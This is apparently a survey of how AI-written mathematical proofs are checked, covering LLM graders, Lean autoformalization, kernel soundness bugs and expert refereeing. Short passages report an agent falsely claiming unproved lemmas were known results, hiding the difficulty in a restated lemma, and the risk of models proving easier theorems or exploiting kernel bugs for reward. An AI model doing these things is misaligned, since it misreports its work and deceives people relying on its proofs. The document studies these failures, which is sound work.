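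Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from training a model to write solutions that are easy to check. They divided the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other, the translator, rewrites each solution in a form that a small verifier can check, without changing the answer. In their experiment with small, older models, the solver got 57.0% of the answers right and the translator 56.9%, while a single model trained in the original way got 22.3%. Dividing the work therefore preserved accuracy in their experiment, but they did not test whether human readers find the translated solutions easier to check.

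Both studies count a solution as "correct" whenever its final answer matches the key, so the verifier also learns to accept invalid arguments that reach the right answer. Developers would need reliable labels for the arguments themselves to train a model to write checkable proofs of theorems, and such labels are scarce.

People who read the more legible solutions can also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that most work on verifying model outputs either uses verification for training or assumes that people check correctly.

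### What passing a check does not guarantee

None of these methods can guarantee that an accepted proof is valid. In all of them, a pass means that a language model found no error it classed as serious. Even if one model checks a proof 64 times and accepts it every time, it may have made the same mistake each time.

A grader's measured error rates give some indication of its reliability, but only on proofs like those in the test. Both training and search change the proofs that reach the grader. If a prover keeps revising its work until the grader reports no errors, it removes the errors the grader detects and leaves the rest. The remaining wrong proofs will be harder to detect than the ones used to measure the grader.

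To find out how often a system accepts wrong proofs in practice, experts would have to read a random sample of the proofs it has accepted. If they read 300 and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the accepted proofs were wrong. After the developers retrained the prover or moved to a different field of mathematics, they would need a new sample.

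## Can informal solutions be translated into formal proofs automatically?

Lean's kernel can guarantee that a proof is valid, which LLM graders can't, but only if the proof is written in Lean. Autoformalization systems can now translate the proofs of many competition problems and textbook theorems into Lean, as well as some whole research papers. The translation can go wrong when the system misstates something or when the mathematics relies on theory that Mathlib lacks.

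### From prose to Lean

Suppose a solution reads: "The product of two odd numbers is odd. So if x is odd, then x² is odd, and therefore x³ is odd too." A system might begin by writing this:

```lean
import Mathlib

lemma odd_times_odd (x y : ℤ) (hx : Odd x) (hy : Odd y) :
    Odd (x * y) := by
  sorry

theorem odd_cube (x : ℤ) (hx : Odd x) : Odd (x * x * x) := by
  exact odd_times_odd (x * x) x (odd_times_odd x x hx hx) hx
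```

The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts it with a warning, so a system can confirm that the parts fit together before it proves them. Here the theorem follows from the lemma, and only the lemma still needs a proof.

The whole process has five stages.

1. Translate the statement into Lean, along with any definitions it needs.
2. Break the proof into lemmas, with `sorry` in place of each proof.
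3. Prove the lemmas, starting with those that don't depend on other unproved ones.
4. Compile the file, so that Lean reports errors and any `sorry` that remains.
5. Repair whatever failed by rewriting a proof, splitting a lemma or correcting a statement, then compile again.

*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides this work among separate agents, all running on GPT-5.5. One agent drafts the skeleton. A second compares the main theorems with the intended ones before any proving starts, since a mistake there could waste hours of work. Other agents then prove one lemma each and cannot change its statement. If they find a fault in it, they report it to a repair agent that has access to the original paper. Automatic checks reject any change that doesn't compile or that leaves a lemma unused, because unused lemmas suggest that the system is no longer working towards the theorem.

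If a lemma is too hard, the system can split it again. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, show this for Erdős problem 125. The problem concerns sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether such sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, for every large enough N. The answer is no. The agent first put most of the difficulty into a single lemma, which its proving tool could not prove. It then added two smaller lemmas, one about powers of 3 that lie close to powers of 4 and one about the gaps between sums at those sizes. With these, the tool completed the proof.

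Splitting a proof into parts can also save money. *LEVER* (2026) compared a system that does this with one that keeps the whole proof in a single conversation. With a budget of $3 per problem, the system that split proofs solved 96.3% of 80 test problems, compared with 80.0% for the other, and cost 34% less.

### Where translation goes wrong

When research mathematics is formalized, stating results correctly seems to cause more failures than proving them, for intermediate lemmas as well as the main theorem. In LeanMarathon's longest run, the repair agent recorded 32 defects. It attributed 26 to the Lean version departing from a sound argument and 6 to gaps in the paper. In another run, the system misstated a lemma, and a special case of it implied 1 ≤ 0. Elsewhere, a bound on a series held even if the series diverged, because Mathlib defines the sum of a divergent series as 0. The system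 had to add the assumption that the series converges, which a human reader would have taken for granted.

In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a larger test. Their system translated 20 papers on mathematical optimization, and every resulting project compiled without a `sorry`. Experts compared the Lean versions with the papers and judged 473 of 494 items faithful. Lean had accepted every proof, so all 21 faults were in what the system had stated.

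Other tests have given much worse results. In *AIProver*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) report that the best agent on the ShadowBench benchmark produced Lean statements that compiled for 61.8% of the research-level theorems, but only 11.2% matched the original meaning. Bai and colleagues had the advantages of a narrow field, a system that read each paper as a whole, and a library of background results they had prepared.

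That library was important because missing theory can stop a translation. Bai and colleagues first had to formalize part of a textbook on convex analysis, since much of what the papers relied on was absent from Mathlib or in an awkward form. Similarly, the paper on Erdős problem 1196 that LeanMarathon worked on needed a fact about the Dirichlet eta function, a relative of the Riemann zeta function, that had no proof in Mathlib. The system took five rounds of repair to reduce this fact to more basic ones about probability distributions, which it then proved.

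LeanMarathon failed to formalize the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which relies on a large body of algebraic number theory. The system does not allow unproved axioms, so the agent that writes the skeleton invented a dummy object in place of a number field. The file compiled but proved nothing of interest, and the run stalled when later steps needed an actual number field. A formal version of the disproof now exists, so the run failed because too much theory was missing, not because the disproof can't be formalized.

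Prose also compresses steps that Lean needs in full. The proof for Erdős problem 1217 takes about 62 lines in the paper, with no intermediate lemmas, while LeanMarathon's version has roughly 84 lemmas, theorems and definitions. A step described as "a routine calculation" became about 14 lemmas, and the phrase "an induction gives" became a construction with 22 parts. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* addresses this problem by rewriting informal proofs before translation, replacing words such as "similarly" and "obviously" with explicit steps.

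Repair can introduce new errors. An earlier version of LeanMarathon did not show the paper to its repair agent. When a lemma failed, the agent invented theory that the paper did not use, and after about twelve days none of the four target theorems had a complete proof. With access to the paper and stricter rules for reporting a lemma as faulty, the system finished in about three days. Paper2Lean allows its agents to add an assumption to a theorem after repeated failures. This is legitimate if the paper makes the assumption elsewhere, but otherwise the system has proved a weaker theorem.

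### Translating a proof or searching for one

A system that starts from a Lean statement can also ignore the informal proof and search for its own. Consider a competition problem from *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States*. If a, m and c are whole numbers, none of them negative, with a + m + c = 12, show that

amc + am + mc + ac ≤ 112.

The informal proof starts from the identity

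(a + 1)(m + 1)(c + 1) = amc + am + mc + ac + 13.

The three factors on the left add up to 15, so their product is at most 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. Subtracting 13 gives 112. The Lean proof instead bounds each variable between 0 and 12 and checks all 13³ = 2,197 combinations, which would be tedious by hand but is easy for a computer.

Both proofs reach the inequality, but the Lean proof is not evidence that the informal one is valid. A formal proof tests an informal one only if it follows the same argument.

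Translating a proof into formal language can expose gaps in it. While formalizing a published proof about irrational sums, LeanMarathon found a step that used the bound aₙ ≥ eⁿ for every index in a block ending at R + 1. The proof's assumptions guaranteed the bound at R + 1 but not at R. The repair agent changed an earlier lemma to allow for this case, and the theorem still held.

A translation can also correct an error without reporting it. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls this silent correction, meaning that the informal step is invalid but its Lean version is true. *LeanSide* (2026) measured how faithfully a system translated steps from students' proofs. Experts judged the system unfaithful on 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, so that the dimensions no longer matched.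 Lean would not compile the step as written, and the repair loop, which runs until the file compiles, corrected the slip. Such a loop can therefore remove errors that a grader needs to find.

### AlphaProof and rewards from the kernel

AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that Hubert and colleagues described in 2025, searches for proofs directly in Lean. Given a formal theorem, it proposes tactics, and Lean returns the goals that remain after each one. A tree search selects which partial proofs to extend. When Lean accepts a complete proof, the system receives a reward for reinforcement learning. Unlike final-answer checking, this method never rewards an invalid argument, because Lean's kernel checks every step.

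Hubert and colleagues trained AlphaProof on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean. A mistranslated problem can still be useful for training, because a correct proof of it is still a correct proof, even though it proves a different theorem from the one intended. For the hardest competition problems, AlphaProof also generated variants of the problem and trained on those before returning to the original.

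At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof worked on the algebra, number theory and combinatorics problems, while a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled geometry. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal. However, *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts had first translated the problems into the systems' formal languages. The score is therefore evidence of how well the systems could prove formal statements, but not of how well they could translate prose into them.

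The kernel's reward is reliable when someone else supplies the statement, but a model that writes both the statement and the proof could earn the reward by stating an easier theorem. Jana and colleagues therefore trained AIProver with a reward that also depends on whether the Lean statement matches a reference version. A complete proof of the wrong theorem earns 0.30, an incomplete proof of the right theorem earns 0.50, and a complete proof of the right theorem earns at least 0.90.

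Newer systems have overtaken AlphaProof on competition problems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification (2026)* reports that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition in Lean. Many newer systems let a general-purpose language model write Lean, read the error messages and try again.

### What it costs to solve open problems in Lean

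Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this approach on open questions by running an agent called AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Lean statements of open Erdős problems in a public collection. The agent proved or disproved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. Experts checked afterwards that the nine Lean statements captured the conjectures.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements belong to only seven numbered problems, because the collection includes parts and variants. They consider four of the seven unambiguously resolved. Two of the others remain open because the agent had settled only some of the parts or a variant.

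The cost per success also leaves out the 344 failures. If every search had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per resolved statement. Failed searches may well have cost more, because the agent could make up to 3,000 rounds of attempts before giving up.

A much simpler agent, made up of copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked separately with only Lean's feedback, also solved all nine problems in a later test, though the full system was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest. The test included only problems the full system had already solved, so it doesn't show how the simple agent would have done on all 353. Neither AlphaProof alone nor agents based on smaller models solved any of the nine. *h1* (2026) reports that a newer prover solved five of six of these problems but hit Lean's time limits in every attempt at problem 125.

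The failures show why a complete formal proof matters. The agent often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different form, even when its instructions forbade this. In other cases it left a lemma unproved and claimed it was a known result, but no such result existed. Language models make the same mistakes in prose, where a reader may overlook them, but in Lean the remaining `sorry` marks the gap.

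Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI's benchmark of 68 open problems, as a more controlled test. Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, chose the conjectures for their interest and difficulty. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with no internet access and limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded twice, disproving problem 74 for $218 and proving problem 126 for $247. Counting the failures, Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost at roughly $10,000 per solution.

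More attempts and larger budgets brought the number of resolved conjectures to five, at a total cost of more than $220,000. One of the new ones was problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931. It concerns sets of n positive integers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest element is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest element must be at least some fixed positive multiple of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture in two of four attempts, which cost $405 and $1,384. It also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures but resolved none of them.

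Translating a finished proof is a different task from finding one, since the argument already exists. LeanMarathon formalized seven theorems from two research papers in three runs. The runs cost $189, $257 and $624, a total of $1,070 for 258 lemmas and theorems, or about $4 each. The commercial agent Aristotle failed on both papers.

| System or test | What the system receives | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
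| AlphaProof Nexus (Tsoukalas and colleagues, May 2026) | Lean statements of open problems | 9 of 353 resolved | A few hundred dollars per success, excluding failures |
| LeanMarathon (Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) | Two papers with proofs | All 7 target theorems formalized | $1,070 in total |
| FrontierMath Erdős (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026) | Lean statements of open problems | 2 of 68 resolved by the best model | About $10,000 per success, including failures |
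| AIProver with Claude Code (Jana and colleagues, October 2026) | Theorems with informal proofs, mostly from an older formal library | 79.8% formalized correctly within four attempts | $1.55 per attempt |
| Paper2Lean (Bai and colleagues, November 2026) | 20 papers with proofs | All compiled, with 95.7% of items faithful | 11 to 275 million tokens per paper |

The success rates are not comparable, because the first and third tests required new mathematics. But the contrast suggests that finding a proof of an important open problem is still much harder than translating a known proof, at least where the background theory is available.

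### Should people stop grading proofs in prose?

Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, argues that benchmarks for grading informal proofs measure the wrong thing. If a system can formalize a proof, the kernel will check it automatically and without error, but no formal check can settle whether the formal theorem is the intended one. Miranda considers writing the formal statement the bottleneck and proving it tractable, so he wants researchers to judge the statement. He mainly criticizes QEDBENCH, the expert-graded test by Gonzalez and colleagues.

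Paper2Lean's results fit this view well, because every proof compiled and all the faults were in the statements. The cost figures also offer some support. Gonzalez and colleagues needed about 46 minutes of expert time per proof. Four attempts with AIProver and Claude Code cost about $6, far less than an expert would charge for that time, although someone still has to check the resulting statement.

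Others stress that much mathematics is still expensive or impossible to formalize. Adamczewski and Bloom chose Lean for their benchmark but acknowledge that this excludes conjectures that Mathlib's definitions can't express without long additions. They also warn that a model may find a correct argument but fail to formalize it, and that rebuilding missing background results can take more work than the argument itself. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes a Lean benchmark of theorems from recent papers as substantially more expensive to build and run than the project's other research benchmarks. According to Jana and colleagues, no model has proved more than 20% of the Lean benchmark's theorems. They also report that Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem took eleven days and six billion output tokens. Even OpenAI, with its large resources, supplied complete Lean proofs for fewer than half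 of its October 2026 results.

The low scores on theorems from recent papers are weaker evidence against Miranda than they seem, because models in that test receive the statement but no proof, so they have to find the argument as well as formalize it. The stronger objection is that when AIProver fails on a theorem, the informal proof may be wrong, or it may be right but hard to translate. An LLM grader is less reliable, but it can grade every proof.

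Miranda's proposal works much better for certifying theorems than for grading solutions. Any formal proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true. But grading a student, or testing how well a model reasons in prose, requires judging the text as written. A successful translation is poor evidence that the text is correct, because the translator may have silently fixed its errors.

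The objection that formalization takes too much work should weaken as libraries grow, because each piece of background theory needs formalizing only once. LeanMarathon reused all 59 parts of its earlier work unchanged when it worked on two more theorems from the paper on problem 1196. Progress will probably be uneven, though. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that they succeeded mostly in fields such as combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization, where Mathlib is mature and problems often divide into manageable parts.

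## What does a machine-checked proof leave unchecked?

When Lean accepts a proof, its kernel confirms that a formal statement follows from certain definitions and axioms. People still have to find out whether that is the statement they wanted and whether anything interfered with the check. In a 2026 post on his blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, the Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask about a Lean project, especially one written by an AI: is the formal statement right, does the code compile, does it prove that statement, and is the proof valid?

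### Statements that look right

One of Buzzard's examples looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. In slightly different notation, it reads:

```lean
import Mathlib

def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

In words, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean compiles the file anyway, because the file only defines the statement and contains no proof of it.

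Anyone who attempted a proof would discover this mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author meant to exclude zero but wrote a < 0, no natural number would meet the condition. The statement would then be trivially true, and Lean would accept a short proof of it.

Statement fidelity, the match between a formal statement and the informal one it stands for, is easy to judge in a two-line example but much harder when the statement needs new definitions. Mathlib lacks some of the concepts in the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, so one Lean version relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code. Buzzard also discusses the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The company Axiom has proved it in Lean. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from an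 AI-generated library called Tau Ceti, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. They include the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked those definitions carefully.

He considers Axiom's proof the best evidence that the statement is right, but a proof rules out only some mistakes in the statement. The theorem is that every finite simple group appears on the list. If Tau Ceti defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. But if a definition were loose enough to let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would be weaker and still provable.

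For some famous problems, Mathlib supplies a formal statement that its maintainers have checked. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* gives Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis as examples. For other theorems, a Lean expert has to confirm that the formal statement matches the one in ordinary language. The formal theorem may also be a lesser result from a paper instead of its main one, as in about 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code in OpenAI's October 2026 release.

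### Compiling the code

Someone other than the author should compile the project, preferably on a machine they control. Compiling Lean code also runs programs contained in it, and AI-generated code could in theory delete Buzzard's files, so he uses a sandbox, an isolated environment.

Checking large projects takes more than an ordinary computer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, about five times as many as Mathlib. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at it, his machine quickly ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there. Most mathematicians don't have such a machine, so they have to rely on reports from people who do.

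### Axioms and placeholders

Lean lets authors add axioms, including false ones. This file compiles:

```lean
axiom shift (n : Nat) : n = n + 1

theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 5 := shift 4
```

The command `#print axioms two_plus_two` exposes the trick by listing `shift` among the axioms the theorem depends on. A proof with no added axioms depends on at most three standard ones. `propext` makes equivalent statements equal, `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal when they are grouped into classes, and `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that isn't empty. If a proof relies on a step that the author skipped with `sorry`, the list includes `sorryAx`.

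*Did you prove it?* warns that even with a clean list of axioms, an author can redefine the natural numbers or their operations so that a theorem looks like Fermat's but means something different. A tool called Comparator guards against this. The person checking the proof writes the intended statement in a separate file that imports only trusted definitions, and Comparator tests whether the project proves exactly that statement.

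The ticks in Lean's editor are weaker evidence. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a few nonsensical lines that Lean 4.33.1 displayed as a checked proof. They exploited a fault in a function that cuts pieces out of text. The fault was outside the kernel, and Lean's developers have since repaired it.

### The kernel bugs of 2026

A kernel can fail because its logic contains a contradiction or because its programmers made a mistake. Hales offers some reassurance about the logic. Lean uses a form of type theory, and in a 1997 paper Benjamin Werner showed how to translate ordinary set theory into a closely related type theory. He also translated a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore give a contradiction in the extended set theory, and few mathematicians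 expect to find one there.

Programming mistakes are the more practical worry. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it, but it was invalid.

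De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the bug to a missing check in Lean's kernel. Lean users define many types by listing the ways to build their members. When a definition nests one such type inside another, the kernel creates an auxiliary type. If a parameter played no part in building the members, it disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. An ill-formed expression there could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, from which any statement follows. Lean's front end would have caught the expression, so an attacker had to send the definition straight to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` on July 28, and the developers posted a fix an hour after his report.

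This was the second such repair in a week. According to the release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin had found an earlier bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug didn't affect proofs checked with Comparator, but according to the notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the Collatz bug did.

Nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language, also accepted the disproof. Nanoda checked the spot that Lean's kernel did not, but the version Kumar used had a different bug, which its developers had fixed about a week earlier. The disproof exploited both bugs.

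Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, took this as evidence against Lean's design. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) argues that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel. Isabelle's kernel lets only the basic rules of inference create theorems, so it doesn't need to store complete proofs for a second program to check. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Researchers were looking for those bugs on purpose, so none had let a false theorem into use, but they show that a second checker can help. A second checker helps less when it shares code with the first. The checker lean4lean had the Collatz bug too, because that part of it was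 ported from Lean's kernel.

By October, Lean came with four additional checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. Con-leche has a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction if the underlying set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the assurance is partly circular, and a compiler fault could still cause errors. To reduce the risk from the compiler, the developers translated con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm.

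Some people also worried that an AI might exploit a kernel bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent attempt this unless asked to. He led the work on con-leche, so he has followed the matter closely, but an exploit could have gone unnoticed.

### A correct formal proof beside a flawed solution

Even if the statement is right and the kernel has no bugs, a formal proof certifies the theorem, not the prose it came from. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, demonstrate this with a polynomial. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra an argument along these lines:

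> The number −1 is a double root and 1 is a single root. The polynomial is therefore (x − 1)(x + 1)², and neither factor is negative for x ≥ −1.

The argument has the roots the wrong way round. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The last claim is wrong as well, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1. The researchers asked the model to write this argument as a Lean proof. It found the right factorization and returned a correct proof. A proof of that kind can be very short:

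```lean
import Mathlib

theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) ^ 2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

This is a silent repair, like those *LeanSide* found in translations of students' proofs. Bastounis and colleagues point out that a system given a wrong proof can produce one that Lean accepts only by departing from the original.

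Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, measured how often this happens. They made 2,637 small edits to competition problems and their solutions, such as changing one number, reversing one symbol or deleting the reason for a step. Seven models then translated the edited texts into Lean. One edit changed "Rewrite 4 as 2²" to "Rewrite 4 as 5²", but the translation still had 2².

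| Model | Share of changed numbers and symbols in proofs that the translation kept |
|---|---|
| ProofBridge, built for translating proofs | 41.8% |
| ProofFlow, built for translating proofs | 26.1% |
| Five other models, on average | 6.3% |

The percentages leave out translations in which neither the original nor the edited version could be found. Most of the models were small, and all were told to produce Lean code that compiles, which encourages repair. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model, also restored the original number or symbol more than 90% of the time.

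*FaithformBench* tested a narrower task, in which a system translates only the claim made in a single step, without having to prove it. All four systems trained specially for translation often turned false steps into true statements, and the systems that translated correct steps best did this most often. One step started from 3ˣ = 5, and the researchers had changed the correct value, 45, to 51. A system called Kimina translated x as a natural number instead of a real number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false conclusion followed from an impossible premise. General-purpose models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned false steps into true statements far less often in this test. The two tests differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that a translator is more faithful when it doesn't also have to make the proof succeed.

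A written proof and its formal version can also differ when neither contains a known error. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up" in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid. It published a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that one lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. The paper's argument uses a sum of terms of size 1/(1 + |k|)³, while the Lean proof uses a similar sum with exponent 4. A bound on the pressure also differs in both form and proof.

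The weaker estimates are enough for the formal proof, so the differences cast no doubt on the main theorem. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's sharper lemma can't rely on Lean and has to check the written argument. Even if the Lean proof were translated back into prose, someone would still have to compare the new prose with the old.

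Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, in general, resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. This rules out a perfect automatic translator. The result has little bearing on ordinary solutions, where a competent reader can usually tell what the writer meant.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

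The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, is about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all zeros of this function, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, have real part 1/2. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He also proved the corresponding statement for a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions.

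The proof came as 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines, and a four-page note instead of a conventional paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof, judging it by Buzzard's four questions.

| Question | What the checkers found |
|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | It is Mathlib's own definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. |
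| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools confirmed an exact match. |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it. |

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and that the project's Mathlib files are identical to the official ones. Nanoda checked the exported proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche in just over three. A few runs hit technical limits. For example, the version of con-leche supplied with Lean didn't support one kind of definition in the proof, but a newer version did. Rubinstein repeated the main checks on computers at the University of Waterloo and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized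 Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

The extra checkers were a sensible precaution because Alpöge's project used Lean 4.33.1, the version in which Ilunga had displayed the bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that some of the project's code also bypassed Lean's front end, so the kernel was the only safeguard for those parts. The communities therefore ran their checkers on an inert export, a file that lists the proof's contents but can't run code. A hidden error would now have to get past several programs written in different languages, two of which have formal proofs of their own reliability.

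Readers still lack an explanation they can follow. Maier reports that the Lean files contain no comments and that Alpöge has not mastered large parts of the argument. Alpöge drafted a prose version with Claude that ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it. His note only outlines the strategy, which adapts Stepanov's method. That method proves an analogous result about curves by constructing polynomials that vanish to high order at many points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this kind of vanishing, and Alpöge credits Claude with the idea for a substitute.

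Rubinstein has begun writing a guide with the help of three AI systems. Its second version, dated November 22, has 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality about sums over powers of primes, along with some other estimates. It reduces the inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. A reader still has to rely on the Lean proof for those.

### Whether anyone has to understand a proof

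*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), by Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, criticized attempts to prove computer programs correct. It argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which they read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use the result in other work. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis expected proofs about programs to be so long and tedious that nobody would read them, so this process would never begin.

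Alpöge's proof fits their description of an unreadable proof, yet experts trusted it within a day. A social process did take place, but it concerned the statement, the software and the checkers instead of the argument. Volunteers have also combined the result with an existing formalization to obtain Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption without understanding why it holds.

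In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), published on the site Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this belief is basically an appeal to authority. He would claim to know a result only after studying the proof and convincing himself. This is a demanding standard, since mathematicians routinely cite theorems whose proofs they have never read, and the referees who approved those proofs make more mistakes than Lean's kernel does.

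Friedman's other argument, that skepticism is a way to learn, is stronger. He uses an example from the mathematician David Bessis, in which someone who doubts that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points tries to picture a third. They fail, and in the process they see why the claim is true. Over the years, this habit builds the intuition that lets experienced mathematicians quickly spot which conditions a theorem needs. A reader doesn't get this practice from a Lean certificate.

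Hales, by contrast, writes that he cares about the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science. For that purpose, a formal proof is better than a readable one that might contain a mistake. A formal proof can also help people who want an explanation, because they know the theorem is true and can have Lean check each attempt to simplify the proof. Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler and plans to write it up properly. By November 25, Rubinstein was checking a shortened version.

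## What would expert inspection at scale require?

A Lean proof doesn't show that the prose beside it is correct, and most model-written solutions have no Lean proof. If the written argument matters, an expert has to read it. Models write proofs much faster than specialists can referee them, so it helps to know how long a careful reading takes and how best to use the specialists' time.

### How First Proof graded 39 solutions

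The second batch of First Proof, from June 2026, is a well-documented example of careful grading. The organisers collected ten research problems, each with a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. As *First Proof Second Batch* explains, they themselves ran four AI systems on the problems, so that nobody could help the models. Solutions were limited to 12 pages. One system returned nothing for one problem because of server errors, which left 39 solutions to grade.

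The people who wrote the problems suggested referees, and after several rounds of invitations the organisers had three specialists for each problem, 30 in all. The referees met at Harvard for two days. Each solution went to two or three of them, depending on how intricate the editors thought it was. The solutions carried animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, and only the editors knew which system had written each one.

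Referees gave the most weight to correctness. They could ask one another mathematical questions, but only for clarification, and they had to reach their own judgements. Each recommended one of four verdicts, and the editors turned the recommendations into a single decision.

| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any remaining disagreement is about style. | 5 |
| Minor revisions | There are a few errors that are easy to correct. | 12 |
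| Major revisions | The strategy may work, but repairing the proof takes significant effort. | 3 |
| Reject | It is not clear that the strategy can be saved. | 19 |

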